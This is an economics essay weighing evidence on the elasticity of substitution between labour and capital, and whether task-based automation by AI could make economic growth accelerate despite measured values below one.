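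That jump adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 and raises the AI sector to 8% of the economy. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. If both happen, the addition to GDP is 58 points and the AI sector reaches 39% of the economy. They call this their singularity scenario, though 58 points over about four years averages roughly 12% a year, which is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

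They infer from share prices that the chance of another jump after 2030 is about 4% a year. Expected long-run growth is about 7%, but the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because growth is so uncertain that people also value safe assets more. This weakens the argument that low interest rates rule out expectations of fast growth. The uncertainty would instead raise the extra return that investors demand on shares, by about 3 percentage points.

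The inference depends on the managers' judgement being sound. If they are overinvesting, the same calculation would predict a productivity boom that never happens, as it might have done for telecommunications in 1999. The inference also has little bearing on σ, because both sectors in this model have Cobb-Douglas production functions with the same fixed capital share. Capital's share of the whole economy therefore stays constant however large the AI sector grows.

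AI's growing share of the economy also depends on the assumption that the output of the two sectors can be added together at fixed prices, so that customers buy 2.7 times as much from the AI sector without paying any less per unit. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI-related growth would eventually stall if the products of AI and the physical economy were gross complements, and they treat this possibility as part of the uncertainty about further jumps. If the products were gross complements, the price of AI's output would fall as it became plentiful, and AI's share of the economy could shrink even as its output grew, as happened to computers after 2000.

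## How large is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital?

Published estimates of σ average 0.9, which helps explain why Nordhaus called the evidence ambiguous. But that average is too high, because researchers report large estimates more readily than small ones and because some common methods produce estimates near one regardless of the true value. With corrections for both problems, the evidence mostly supports Hanson's claim that σ is below one, at least for capital as a whole and for past technology.

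### Estimating σ from prices and quantities

The definition of σ suggests a simple method: measure how much firms' ratio of capital to labour changes when wages rise relative to the rental price of machines. The trouble is that technology changes at the same time. Let A be the productivity of capital, as before, and let B be the productivity of labour. With a CES function and competitive markets:

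growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (σ − 1) × growth of A/B

Here w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of using a machine, which economists calculate from the machine's price, interest, depreciation and taxes. They can measure everything in this equation except σ and the last term, the growth of A/B, which they call the bias of technical change.

Other equations use one input at a time, with r and w measured relative to the price of output:

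growth of Y/K = σ × growth of r + (1 − σ) × growth of A

growth of Y/L = σ × growth of w + (1 − σ) × growth of B

The choice between these two equations makes a large difference to the estimate of σ. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 published estimates from 121 studies. Those from the capital equation average 0.5, and those from the labour equation average 1.1. One likely reason is that output per worker, wages and the productivity of labour tend to grow at similar rates over long periods. As a result, a labour equation that leaves out B gives a coefficient near one even if the true σ is 0.3.

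A third approach estimates the production function and both equations together, with the same σ in all of them. In simulations where the true σ was known, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman found that such systems estimated it more accurately than single equations did, especially when they measured every variable relative to a common baseline. Studies that use this baseline method report values about 0.3 lower than others. Many older studies instead replaced the CES function with a simpler approximation around σ = 1, which tends to bias estimates towards one. Gechert and colleagues find that using this approximation raises estimates by about 0.2.

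In a 2025 paper described by Jones and Tonetti, Young estimated a function that combines capital, labour and the materials firms buy from each other, and found a σ of about 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour.

### The same data fit a high σ or a low one

In 1978 Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that σ cannot be identified from data on output, inputs and their prices without a further assumption about technology. Suppose capital per worker grows 3% a year and wages grow 2% a year relative to the cost of machines. If technical change has no bias, the first equation gives σ = 3/2 = 1.5. But a σ of 0.5 fits equally well if labour's productivity grows four percentage points a year faster than capital's, because 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−4) = 3.

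Adding data on output doesn't settle the matter. TFP growth is the average of the growth of A and B, weighted by income shares, so it supplies one more equation. With TFP growth of 1% a year and a capital share of 40%, each row of this table fits all the data exactly:

| σ | Growth of capital's productivity (A) | Growth of labour's productivity (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | −3.2% | 3.8% |
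| 1.25 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Another year of data adds two facts but also two unknowns, because A and B can grow at different rates each year. Every positive value of σ except 1 fits this example, since the capital share is rising and a σ of 1 would keep it constant.

The same thing happens with real data. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, estimated σ for American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010 under three assumptions. With no bias in technical change, σ was 1.9. With a constant bias it was 0.56, and with a bias that could change steadily over time it was 0.69. The first estimate looked the most precise only because assuming no bias removed the main source of uncertainty. With a constant bias, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.07, so these data alone could not rule out a σ of one.

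There is no good reason to expect the bias to be zero, and most recent studies that allow for bias find σ below one. Pol Antràs, for instance, estimated σ for the United States at about one when he assumed no bias, and at 0.6 to 0.9 when he let A and B grow at different constant rates.

Oddly, when estimates of σ are low, capital often seems to become less productive, as in the top row of the table. Antràs found that A fell by 1.3 to 1.6% a year after the war, and Young also found a decline. Someone who thinks machines cannot have been getting worse might therefore doubt the low σ, but Rainer Klump, Peter McAdam and Alpo Willman found a σ below one with A rising by about 0.4% a year. They used official prices for capital goods, which fall less steeply than those Antràs used, so their capital stock grew more slowly and more of output growth was attributed to A. A could also fall while machines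 improve if Jones and Tonetti are right that automation spreads capital over more tasks.

### From factories to a whole sector

Economists can estimate σ without guessing the path of technology if they find wage differences unrelated to it. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses wage differences between American cities and regions. Two factories in the same industry and year can buy much the same machines at much the same price, but one may face higher local wages. If σ is 0.5, the factory with 10% higher wages uses about 5% more capital per worker.

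The study used a census of more than 180,000 factories and adjusted local wages for workers' education, experience and other characteristics. Wage differences between places persist for decades, so firms have had time to adjust to them. The factory-level σ was between 0.3 and 0.5 in most years.

Local wages might still be high because local technology is unusual. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeated the exercise using only the part of wage differences that they could predict from factors outside manufacturing. Some predictions used the national growth of other industries that were important locally. Others used climate and landscape, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

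A sector can substitute more easily than any of its factories, because higher wages also move customers towards factories that use more machines. In the simplest case:

σ of the sector = (1 − χ) × σ of a factory + χ × elasticity of demand

The weight χ measures how much factories differ in their mix of capital and labour. It is zero if they all use the same mix and one if some use only machines and the rest only workers. In American industries χ averages about 0.1. In 1987 the factory-level σ averaged 0.43, and the demand term, adjusted for purchases of materials, averaged 2.9. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68 for a typical industry. Including shifts between industries raises the figure to 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole.

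By 2007 the elasticity had fallen to 0.54, partly because customers had become less willing to switch between producers. Oberfield and Raval put it at 0.5 to 0.7 over the whole period. When they allow for factories opening and closing, their lower bound averages 0.35 and their upper bound averages 0.65.

Under the formula, σ could also rise above one without any factory becoming more flexible. With the 1987 figures, χ would have to be about 0.23, which would require a much wider spread between highly automated factories and the rest than American manufacturing had. The spread is wider in poorer countries, and Raval reports that the same method gives a σ of 1.1 for India. The American σ would rise too if some firms learned to operate with almost no workers while their competitors did not.

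This is probably the best evidence on σ, because it does not depend on how technology changed over time, and because the most likely error, a link between local wages and local technology, would push the estimate towards 1. Its main weakness is that it covers only manufacturing, and services may differ. A factory's response to a local wage also might not match the economy's response to a national one.

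### How long is the long run?

Firms need time to replace machines, redesign buildings and retrain workers, so σ is lower over one year than over ten. The usual estimates could therefore be too low for studying growth over a century.

Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, tried to isolate long-run substitution directly. They filtered out movements in American industries' prices and quantities lasting less than eight years, then checked whether industries in which capital became relatively cheap also increased their ratio of capital to output. Comparing industries within the same year removes any technical change that affects them all equally. Their preferred estimate of σ is 0.40, but it falls to between 0.12 and 0.24 when they include the short-lived movements.

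Oberfield and Raval found a similar pattern by following individual factories. They estimated σ at 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 after full adjustment, not counting any shift of customers between factories.

Both studies confirm that short-run data understate σ, but the correction is not nearly large enough to bring it to one. Eight years is also short compared with the decades over which inventors respond to prices. If wages stay high, more people work on ways to save labour, which could eventually increase substitution beyond what a comparison of existing factories can show. Oberfield and Raval modelled this possibility by letting innovators choose which input to improve. In their model, if σ starts below one, innovation moves it closer to one but never past it. They did not measure how innovation actually responds.

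### Why the published average is too high

Estimates of σ contain random error, so if the true value is 0.4 and the data are poor, some estimates will be negative and others will be above one. A negative σ makes no sense, so a researcher who finds one will probably try a different specification, whereas 1.2 is not obviously wrong. If researchers discard estimates that are too low but keep those that are too high, the published average will be too high. This is publication bias, though much of it happens before anyone submits a paper.

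Gechert and colleagues tested for it by comparing each estimate with its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. Without selective reporting, imprecise estimates should be more scattered than precise ones but no higher on average. They fitted a line:

estimate = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error

The slope shows that imprecise estimates are much higher. The intercept, 0.49, is the average to expect from a perfectly precise study. Four other, more complicated methods gave 0.43 to 0.55. Positive estimates were about six times as likely to be published as negative ones. Suspiciously, 30 estimates fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and only nine fell just below it.

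The line could be misleading if some methods produce estimates that are both larger and less precise. To check this, Gechert and colleagues used only the differences in precision that come from sample size, which lowered the corrected average further, to 0.28.

Publication bias therefore accounts for the fall from 0.9 to about 0.5, and two choices of method account for the rest, down to 0.3. Almost half of the estimates compare countries or states, which may differ in technology as well as in prices. Comparing industries instead lowers the estimate of σ by about 0.2. Leaving out the capital equation raises it by 0.2 or more. The fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is smaller than these two effects combined because many of the studies in the average already use the preferred methods.

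Gechert and colleagues then calculated what an ideal study would find, given everything in the literature, and how the answer changes with its design:

| Design | Implied σ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred methods | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Same, but comparing countries | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Same, but without estimating the production function itself | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
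| Same, but short-run | −0.11 | −0.38 to 0.15 |

None of the intervals reaches one. But the negative short-run figure is impossible, which suggests that adding up corrections can overshoot, so the 0.30 may also be too low. Correcting only for publication bias gives an average of 0.5 and requires fewer judgements about which methods are best. The Federal Reserve also uses 0.5 in its SIGMA model, while the Bank of Finland uses 0.85, close to the uncorrected average.

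Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a higher long-run σ for the whole economy, between 0.45 and 0.87. They also reject a value of one. Part of the difference probably comes from publication bias, which Gechert and colleagues say nobody had corrected for in this literature.

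The two analyses disagree about why estimates differ. Knoblach and colleagues find that the main cause is how researchers model technical change, which is consistent with Raval's three estimates. Gechert and colleagues find that these modelling assumptions have little systematic effect. Both could be right if the assumptions matter greatly in some datasets and hardly at all in others. But the disagreement means the identification problem may still affect the averages. Many of the studies also use the same or similar data, so their thousands of estimates contain much less information than the same number of independent estimates would.

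### Gross and net elasticities

Most estimates use output and returns before depreciation, and so measure a gross elasticity. A net elasticity, measured after depreciation, is always lower. Suppose a machine earns 12% of its value a year and loses 6% to wear. If more machines push the gross return down to 11%, it has fallen by about 8%, but the net return has fallen from 6% to 5%, or about 17%. The same change in capital per worker therefore goes with a larger change in relative prices, which means a lower elasticity. Raval gives the exact relation, which Rognlie derived:

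net σ / gross σ = net capital share / gross capital share

In the United States, capital's gross share averaged about 30% higher than its net share from 1970 to 2010, so a net σ of 1 corresponds to a gross σ of about 1.3. Chirinko and Mallick calculated a larger gap for American corporations in 2013, with capital accumulation raising capital's net share only if the gross σ exceeded 1.68.

Confusing net and gross elasticities makes Piketty's estimate look less unusual than it is. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* he put the net σ at 1.3 to 1.6. The comparable gross figure is 1.7 to 2.1, while the median of several dozen estimates that Raval compiled is 0.54.

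Piketty's method also could not separate σ from technical change. He observed that capital's share of income and the ratio of wealth to income both fell between 1910 and 1950 and rose between 1980 and 2010, and he assumed that the changes in the ratio had caused the changes in the share. He measured capital at market value, which changes with share and house prices even when firms use the same machines. When Raval removed capital gains, the U-shape in the ratio disappeared in all four countries he examined.

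Nordhaus's production function is for gross output, so his condition that σ exceed one can be compared with the usual estimates, which are also gross, without conversion. Very few studies estimate net σ directly. Gechert and colleagues' corrected estimate of net σ is −0.02, but by Rognlie's formula a gross σ of 0.30 implies a net σ of about 0.23, so the direct estimate is probably unreliable.

### The estimate of 1.25

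Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman produced the best-known recent estimate above one. In 2014 they argued that firms around the world had replaced workers with computers and other investment goods because these had become cheaper. They compared long-run trends across countries and found that labour's share of income fell more where the price of investment goods fell more. From this they estimated a σ of 1.25, the same value Nordhaus used in his simulation.

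Long trends are a sensible choice because they give firms time to adjust, but the effect to be measured is small. Suppose capital earns 40% of income in two countries, and capital becomes 25% cheaper relative to wages in only one of them. With a σ of 1.25, the capital share in that country rises to 41.7%. With a σ of 0.5, it falls to 36.6%. Another force that raised the capital share in that country by about five percentage points would therefore make a σ of 0.5 look like 1.25.

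Trade could be such a force. Raval points out that most countries import nearly all of their capital goods, so their price falls fastest where trade barriers come down. Freer trade can also lower labour's share directly, by driving out producers that use a lot of labour. Estimates by Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin imply that Chinese competition reduced the share of income paid as wages and salaries in American manufacturing by about eight percentage points between 1993 and 2010.

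Andrew Glover and Jacob Short re-examined similar cross-country data and concluded that omitted variables had biased the estimate upwards, and that labour and capital are gross complements. Chirinko and Mallick instead object that the method reduces each country's history to a single trend, and so discards slow movements that also contain information about the long run.

Gechert and colleagues calculate that comparing countries raises the implied σ only to 0.50, with an upper limit of 0.81, so it does not by itself produce a value as high as 1.25. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate could still be right for the countries and years they studied, but it depends on the assumption that no other cause of changes in the capital share moved with the price of investment goods. The plant-level estimates depend on a similar assumption about local wages, but Oberfield and Raval could test that assumption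 with several unrelated sources of variation.

### Information capital and AI

These figures for all capital may not apply to Nordhaus's σ, which concerns only information capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly objects to using them for AI, because K "aggregates too many different capital types". The review favours estimates for particular occupations, based on data that link machines, such as diagnostic equipment in health care, to the jobs that use them. It also notes that sophisticated equipment has often replaced less-educated workers while making educated ones more valuable, so one number for all workers can hide opposite effects.

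Oberfield and Raval come somewhat closer to Nordhaus's concept when they leave out buildings. For equipment alone, the factory-level σ was 0.45 in 1987 and 0.47 in 1992, almost the same as for all capital. But most factory equipment in those years was not computers.

The fall in computers' share of income after 2000 implies an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.84 to 0.92. This is higher than most estimates for capital as a whole, but new uses for computers probably inflated it.

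The most direct evidence on AI itself concerns freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to follow firms that had hired through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

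Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had not. Among the heaviest users, AI spending rose by only $0.03 for each dollar cut from freelance spending, compared with $0.30 in the next group. The $0.03 may be slightly low, since the changes he reports for the heaviest users, a 15-point fall in freelance spending and a 0.8-point rise in AI spending, imply about $0.05.

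These numbers show replacement, but they are not estimates of σ. They compare two changes in spending, but estimating σ requires knowing how much the relative price changed. They also don't hold technology fixed. AI systems in 2021 could not do most of this work at any price, so the shift in spending towards AI could come entirely from new abilities rather than a high elasticity.

Another problem with the comparison between firms is that Stevens classified them by their freelance spending in a single quarter. Some of the heaviest users must have been in the middle of an unusually large project, so their spending would have fallen afterwards even without AI. He also notes that the heaviest users were already on a different path in late 2021, and that he could not observe the cost of engineers hired to make the AI systems work.

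### The range the evidence supports

In the United States, σ for labour and all capital is probably between 0.3 and 0.7, given existing technology and about a decade to adjust. A reasonable single estimate is 0.5, because it is close to the average corrected for publication bias, to Young's result and to the lower end of the range for manufacturing. Values of 0.8 or 0.9 are less likely but possible, especially if labour and capital are easier to substitute in services than in manufacturing.

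The elasticity is unlikely to be above one for capital as a whole. Estimates from time series, comparisons between factories and comparisons between industries are all well below one. The time series would not be enough on their own, because their confidence intervals are wide and their results depend on assumptions about technology. But the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so the true value could be above one only if the errors were large and nearly all in the same direction.

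The evidence against an elasticity above one is much weaker for information capital. Computers earn about 3% of private business income, less than a tenth of what all capital earns, so their elasticity could be above one and hardly affect the estimates for capital as a whole. Hanson's objection is therefore sound if σ refers to all capital, as it does in nearly every study. It is less secure against the σ in Nordhaus's model, and estimates made before 2019 cannot rule out a higher value for AI systems that do work no earlier machine could.

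## Does an elasticity below one rule out accelerating growth?

In Nordhaus's own model, an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one does rule out accelerating growth. As long as σ stays below one, labour sets a ceiling on output, and if information capital improved by 50% a year instead of 10%, output would only reach that ceiling sooner. Hanson's objection therefore holds in that model, but the model assumes that σ never changes. In newer models, machines take over tasks from workers, and each task they take over changes the production function that σ describes.

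### Which σ did economists measure?

Even within Nordhaus's model, estimates of σ for all capital are only indirect evidence about information capital. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of every kind of machine, the ratio of all capital to labour rises by roughly the average of each kind of capital's response, weighted by its share of capital income. If information capital earns a tenth of that income and has an elasticity of 1.25, an overall σ of 0.5 requires other capital to have an elasticity of about 0.42. If information capital had an elasticity of 2, other capital would need one of about 0.33. Both figures for other capital are plausible, so an overall estimate of 0.5 hardly constrains Nordhaus's σ.

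The overall σ would depend more on information capital if information capital earned a larger share of capital income. If that share were half, with the same elasticities of 1.25 and 0.42, the overall σ would be about 0.83. A rising σ for all capital, together with a rising income share for computers and software, would therefore support Nordhaus's model. But computers' share has fallen since 2000.

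### Output made from tasks

Task models divide production into tasks, such as ploughing, bookkeeping and driving, each done by a worker or a machine. Aghion and colleagues begin with a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. It combines tasks using a Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, equals one. This elasticity is separate from σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital.

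In Zeira's model, capital's share of income, α, reflects the share of tasks that machines do. Output per worker grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, where g is the rate of general technical progress. With g at 1% a year, raising α from a third to two-thirds would double growth from 1.5% to 3%. But growth and income shares stayed roughly steady for most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued.

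Aghion and colleagues addressed this problem by making tasks gross complements, with ε below one. The tasks that workers still do then limit total output, because extra output from the other tasks cannot make up for a shortage in these. For example, a restaurant with a hundred robot cooks and one human waiter can serve few more meals than the waiter can carry.

Suppose that all tasks are equally important and that machines do a share β of them. Each machine or worker can do one unit of a task. Capital spreads evenly over its tasks, with K/β on each, and labour does the same, with L/(1 − β) on each. If ε is 0.5, output is:

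Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]

As K grows without limit, the first term in the brackets disappears and output approaches L/(1 − β)². The table shows output for one unit of labour.

| Share of tasks that machines do (β) | Output with K = 100 | Output with K = 10,000 | Ceiling with unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | none |

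An economist who measured σ while β stayed the same would find 0.5 in each of the first three rows, even though the ceiling on output is 2,500 times as high in the third row as in the first. In the last row, output equals K and has no ceiling. If firms could also use workers wherever workers are as good as machines, output would be K + L, and labour and capital would be perfect substitutes.

The ceiling rises because automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. When β rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the workforce goes from covering 10% of tasks to covering 1%, so it does ten times as much of each. Capital has to cover slightly more tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that automation therefore has the same effect as making labour more productive and capital less productive. In this example, it multiplies labour's productivity by 100 and cuts capital's by 17%.

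Progress of that kind can sustain growth when σ is below one. If ε is 0.5 and firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year, labour's productivity rises by 2% a year. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, an economy with steady automation settled into a constant growth rate with a capital share of about a third, even though machines eventually did nearly every task.

### Income shares and the pace of growth

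With ε at 0.5, the division of income is:

capital's income / labour's income = [β/(1 − β)]² × L/K

When the elasticity is below one, adding machines lowers capital's share of income, but automating more tasks raises it. With 10,000 machines and one worker, labour earns 99% of income when machines do 90% of tasks, about 50% when they do 99%, and almost nothing when they can do every task. Across these three cases, the wage rises from about 98 to 2,550 and then falls to 1, because a worker is then worth no more than one extra machine.

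*Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* treats estimates of σ "below or around one" as a challenge to the idea that automation explains the fall in labour's share of income. In the task model, that challenge applies if machines only become cheaper or more numerous, but not if they take over new tasks.

Growth can also accelerate in this model without any change in income shares. Aghion and colleagues combine general progress of 2% a year with automation at exactly the pace that keeps the capital share constant. With constant labour, the equation for growth becomes:

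growth of Y = 2% + β × growth of K

As β rises, more of the growth in capital passes through to output. If capital kept pace with output, growth would be 4% a year when β is 0.5 and 20% when β is 0.9. Such an economy could pass Nordhaus's threshold while failing his capital-share test. Automation would keep to the required pace only by coincidence, and Aghion and colleagues call this a "knife-edge" condition. If automation stopped, growth would fall back towards 2%. But the example shows that neither an ε below one nor a flat capital share is enough to rule out acceleration.

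Machines must do every task for growth to rise without limit, but growth could pass 20% a year for a time without full automation. If the automated share of tasks, β, rose from 0.9 to 0.99 over 20 years, the ceiling on output would rise 100-fold, and with enough capital output could grow by about 26% a year. That pace would be hard to maintain. Averaging 20% a year for a century would mean raising output about 83-million-fold, and workers' share of tasks would have to shrink by a factor of 9,100.

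Jones therefore concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' expectations to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

### Measured σ as an upper bound on ε

The table treats all tasks as equal, so it leaves out why firms automate one task before another. Jones and Tonetti let the productivity of machines and workers differ from task to task, and firms use whichever is cheaper for each. They show that output is still a CES function of labour and capital, with elasticity of substitution ε, but only while the set of automated tasks is fixed. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms also switch some tasks to machines, which raises the ratio of capital to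 labour further.

With w for the wage and r for the yearly cost of a machine, the case of identical tasks gives a simple approximation:

change in log(K/L) = ε × change in log(w/r) + (change in β) / [β(1 − β)]

Suppose that ε is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks, and wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines. The first term raises capital per worker by 3%. If firms respond by automating one more task in every hundred, the second term adds another 4%. An economist who observes only the total of 7% would measure σ as 0.7, more than twice ε. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat measured σ as an upper bound on ε, and use that bound to justify their value of 0.3.

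If σ is 0.5, ε is at most 0.5, and the remaining human tasks may limit output more tightly than σ suggests. With machines doing 90% of tasks, output can reach at most 100 times what labour would produce alone if ε is 0.5, 27 times if ε is 0.3 and 10 times if ε is zero. But we cannot tell from σ alone whether growth will accelerate, because this limit also depends on how many tasks still need people.

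Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, and σ is still below one. But the estimates of σ include only some of that automation. When Oberfield and Raval compare factories "at a point in time", the ones that pay higher wages have had good reason to install machines that already exist, so the estimate includes that kind of automation. It doesn't include an invention that reaches every factory at once, because such an invention doesn't cause a difference between factories. Studies that follow one economy over time mostly count inventions as changes in the productivity of labour and capital, not as part of σ.

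Past automation may have been large even though σ was low. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of American TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. The exact figure is doubtful, since they counted automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call a "heroic measurement". But even half of that effect would mean that automation drove much of American growth without making labour and capital gross substitutes. The record is good evidence that σ would stay below one after another partial wave of automation, but it provides little evidence about a wave that covers every task, since no past wave has come close to doing so.

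### An explosion with complementary tasks

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) proves that output can become infinite at a finite date even if ε is below one. In its model, AI learns each task from data, and every unit of a task done by a worker or a machine adds to the data on that task, so workers help train the machines that replace them. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is between zero and one. Data therefore have diminishing returns. If η is 0.25, doubling a machine's productivity takes 16 times as much data.

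The first step of the proof is to show that automation cannot stop partway. If it did, machines would keep improving at their own tasks, and because tasks are complements, the output of those tasks would fall in price. Capital would therefore become ever cheaper relative to labour. Workers would also keep producing data on their own tasks, which would make machines better at those. Eventually a machine could do the next task more cheaply than a worker, so automation would resume.

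With a fixed amount of capital, workers' share of tasks shrinks slowly, as a power of time. If it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of time, the fall from 10% to 1% would take about 100 times as long as the fall to 10% had taken. Growth would also eventually fade.

The second step lets people save and build more machines. Near full automation, output is close to AK, where A is the productivity of machines, so capital grows at the rate sA − d, as in Nordhaus's model. The difference is that A does not rise at a fixed rate. More output means more data as well as more capital, and A rises with some power ω of output. A lower limit on growth then follows, with suitable units:

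growth of Y ≥ s × Y^ω − d

Each doubling of output raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. If η is 0.25 and wear is negligible, ω is 0.2, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, output would become infinite after about 77 years. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In the proof, households choose how much to save, so the result does not depend on a constant saving rate.

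Farboodi and colleagues point out that labour and capital can be gross complements at every moment before the explosion. Workers and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, and this substitutability eventually dominates because firms make use of it in more and more tasks. A very high ε, however, can prevent full automation. If ε exceeds 1/η, capital concentrates in the tasks that already have the most data, and without spillovers of data between tasks, firms may never automate the others. With a low ε, customers need some of everything, so the economy keeps producing data on every task.

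The result is stronger than Nordhaus's, but it also depends on stronger assumptions about technology:

- Machines can learn every task, given enough data. If they could never learn 1% of tasks, the ceiling of 10,000 in the table above would return, at an ε of 0.5.
- More data always make machines more productive, without any upper limit. Farboodi and colleagues derive their formula from the way prediction errors shrink as AI models train on more data. They call the step from smaller errors to higher economic productivity "substantial".
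- Data never lose their value, and every firm can use them free of charge.
- The set of tasks stays the same, and land and other fixed resources do not limit output.

The first assumption matters most. Some tasks may be hard for machines to learn because machines cannot yet do them, and so generate no data from doing them. Farboodi and colleagues expect human work and paid data labelling to overcome this "cold start". That is plausible for legal work or driving, where people can record what they do, but less clear for tasks in which the customer wants a person.

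### How σ can switch

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models the step from almost complete to complete automation. A task consists of two complementary sub-tasks, and within each, people and programmable machines are gross substitutes. If only one sub-task is automatable, better machines make the human sub-task more valuable. Wages rise, labour's share of income climbs towards 100%, and growth eventually stops unless workers become more productive or more numerous. If both sub-tasks are automatable, labour's share falls towards zero and growth continues. Full automation therefore turns people and machines from complements into substitutes without changing either elasticity in the model.

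His examples come from single industries. Kodak automated parts of photography for decades and employed about 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram started in 2010 with 15 founding staff members and sold for more than $1 billion in 2012, because people could use it to share a picture with no human work in between. The comparison is slightly unfair because Instagram depends on phones and data centres that other firms' workers build. An industry can also automate completely while labour still limits the economy as a whole, since customers can spend what they save on services that still need people.

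Growiec's model predicts that σ changes over time, but there is conflicting evidence about the direction. His work with Jakub Mućk suggests that σ in the United States has fallen since the 1980s, while two other studies suggest that it has risen. A decline fits both partial automation and the early stage of full automation, so it could not distinguish them. A lasting rise would fit only the late stage of full automation, which Growiec considered "very unlikely to have happened yet".

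Trammell and Korinek give an even sharper example, in which σ jumps with no earlier trend at all. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of equipment and labour. It is already possible to build a robot that does everything a worker does, but nobody builds one while workers are cheaper. If α is equipment's share of income, robots become worthwhile when:

equipment per worker > price of a robot × α/(1 − α)

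If α is one-third, that happens once a robot costs less than twice as much as one worker's equipment. From then on, investors can put their savings into either equipment or robots, and labour and capital are perfect substitutes at the margin. Measured σ would be one until the switch and infinite afterwards.

Rising wages alone could cause the switch. Suppose robots are 100 times too expensive today and equipment per worker grows 2% a year. If the price of robots doesn't change, they will become worth buying in about 230 years. If their price falls by 10% a year, that will take about 37 years.

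The table compares what each model requires.

| Model | Elasticity | What frees growth from the limit set by labour |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | σ between information capital and everything else | σ above one |
| Aghion and colleagues | ε below one | Machines do every task |
| Farboodi and colleagues | ε can be below one | Machines can learn every task from data |
| Growiec | Below one between sub-tasks, above one within them | Machines can do every essential sub-task |
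| Trammell and Korinek, robot example | σ of one, then infinite | Robots become cheap relative to workers |

Only the first model treats the elasticity that economists measure today as permanent.

### Will full automation raise σ above one?

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that labour and capital have been gross complements but will become gross substitutes. They agree with Hanson about the past, and they offer evidence beyond the usual estimates. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. By contrast, in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady, whereas each technical advance could have raised the growth rate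 permanently if labour were already inessential.

Their claim about the future depends on defining full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. This definition makes the claim nearly true by construction, because an economy in which machines can replace every human product has no weak links. The disagreement is over whether such an economy will ever exist. The robot example gives one reason to expect it, since wages that keep rising will eventually exceed the cost of any machine that can do the same work.

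But the meaning of "close substitute" depends on customers as well as on engineers. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers people who value both machine-made goods (K) and human services (L), with satisfaction equal to:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten of the eleven possible units of satisfaction, so people could live quite well without human services. But people tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful, so spending moves to human services and growth slows. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to customers and L is one, labour earns 9% of income when K is one, 52% when K is five and 99% when K is ten. Forethought nonetheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero.

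Trammell also doubts one part of the standard argument. In a note added to the essay, he suggests that a "flying geese" process, in which new goods act like Baumol's slow-growing sectors, might slow or even block the acceleration. He thinks this probably wouldn't last for ever.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier, perhaps enough to raise σ above one, but argues that this would not be enough for capital to grow without limit. Savers will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. AI equipment loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30% a year and savers require 3%, each new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might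 settle at 70% or 80%.

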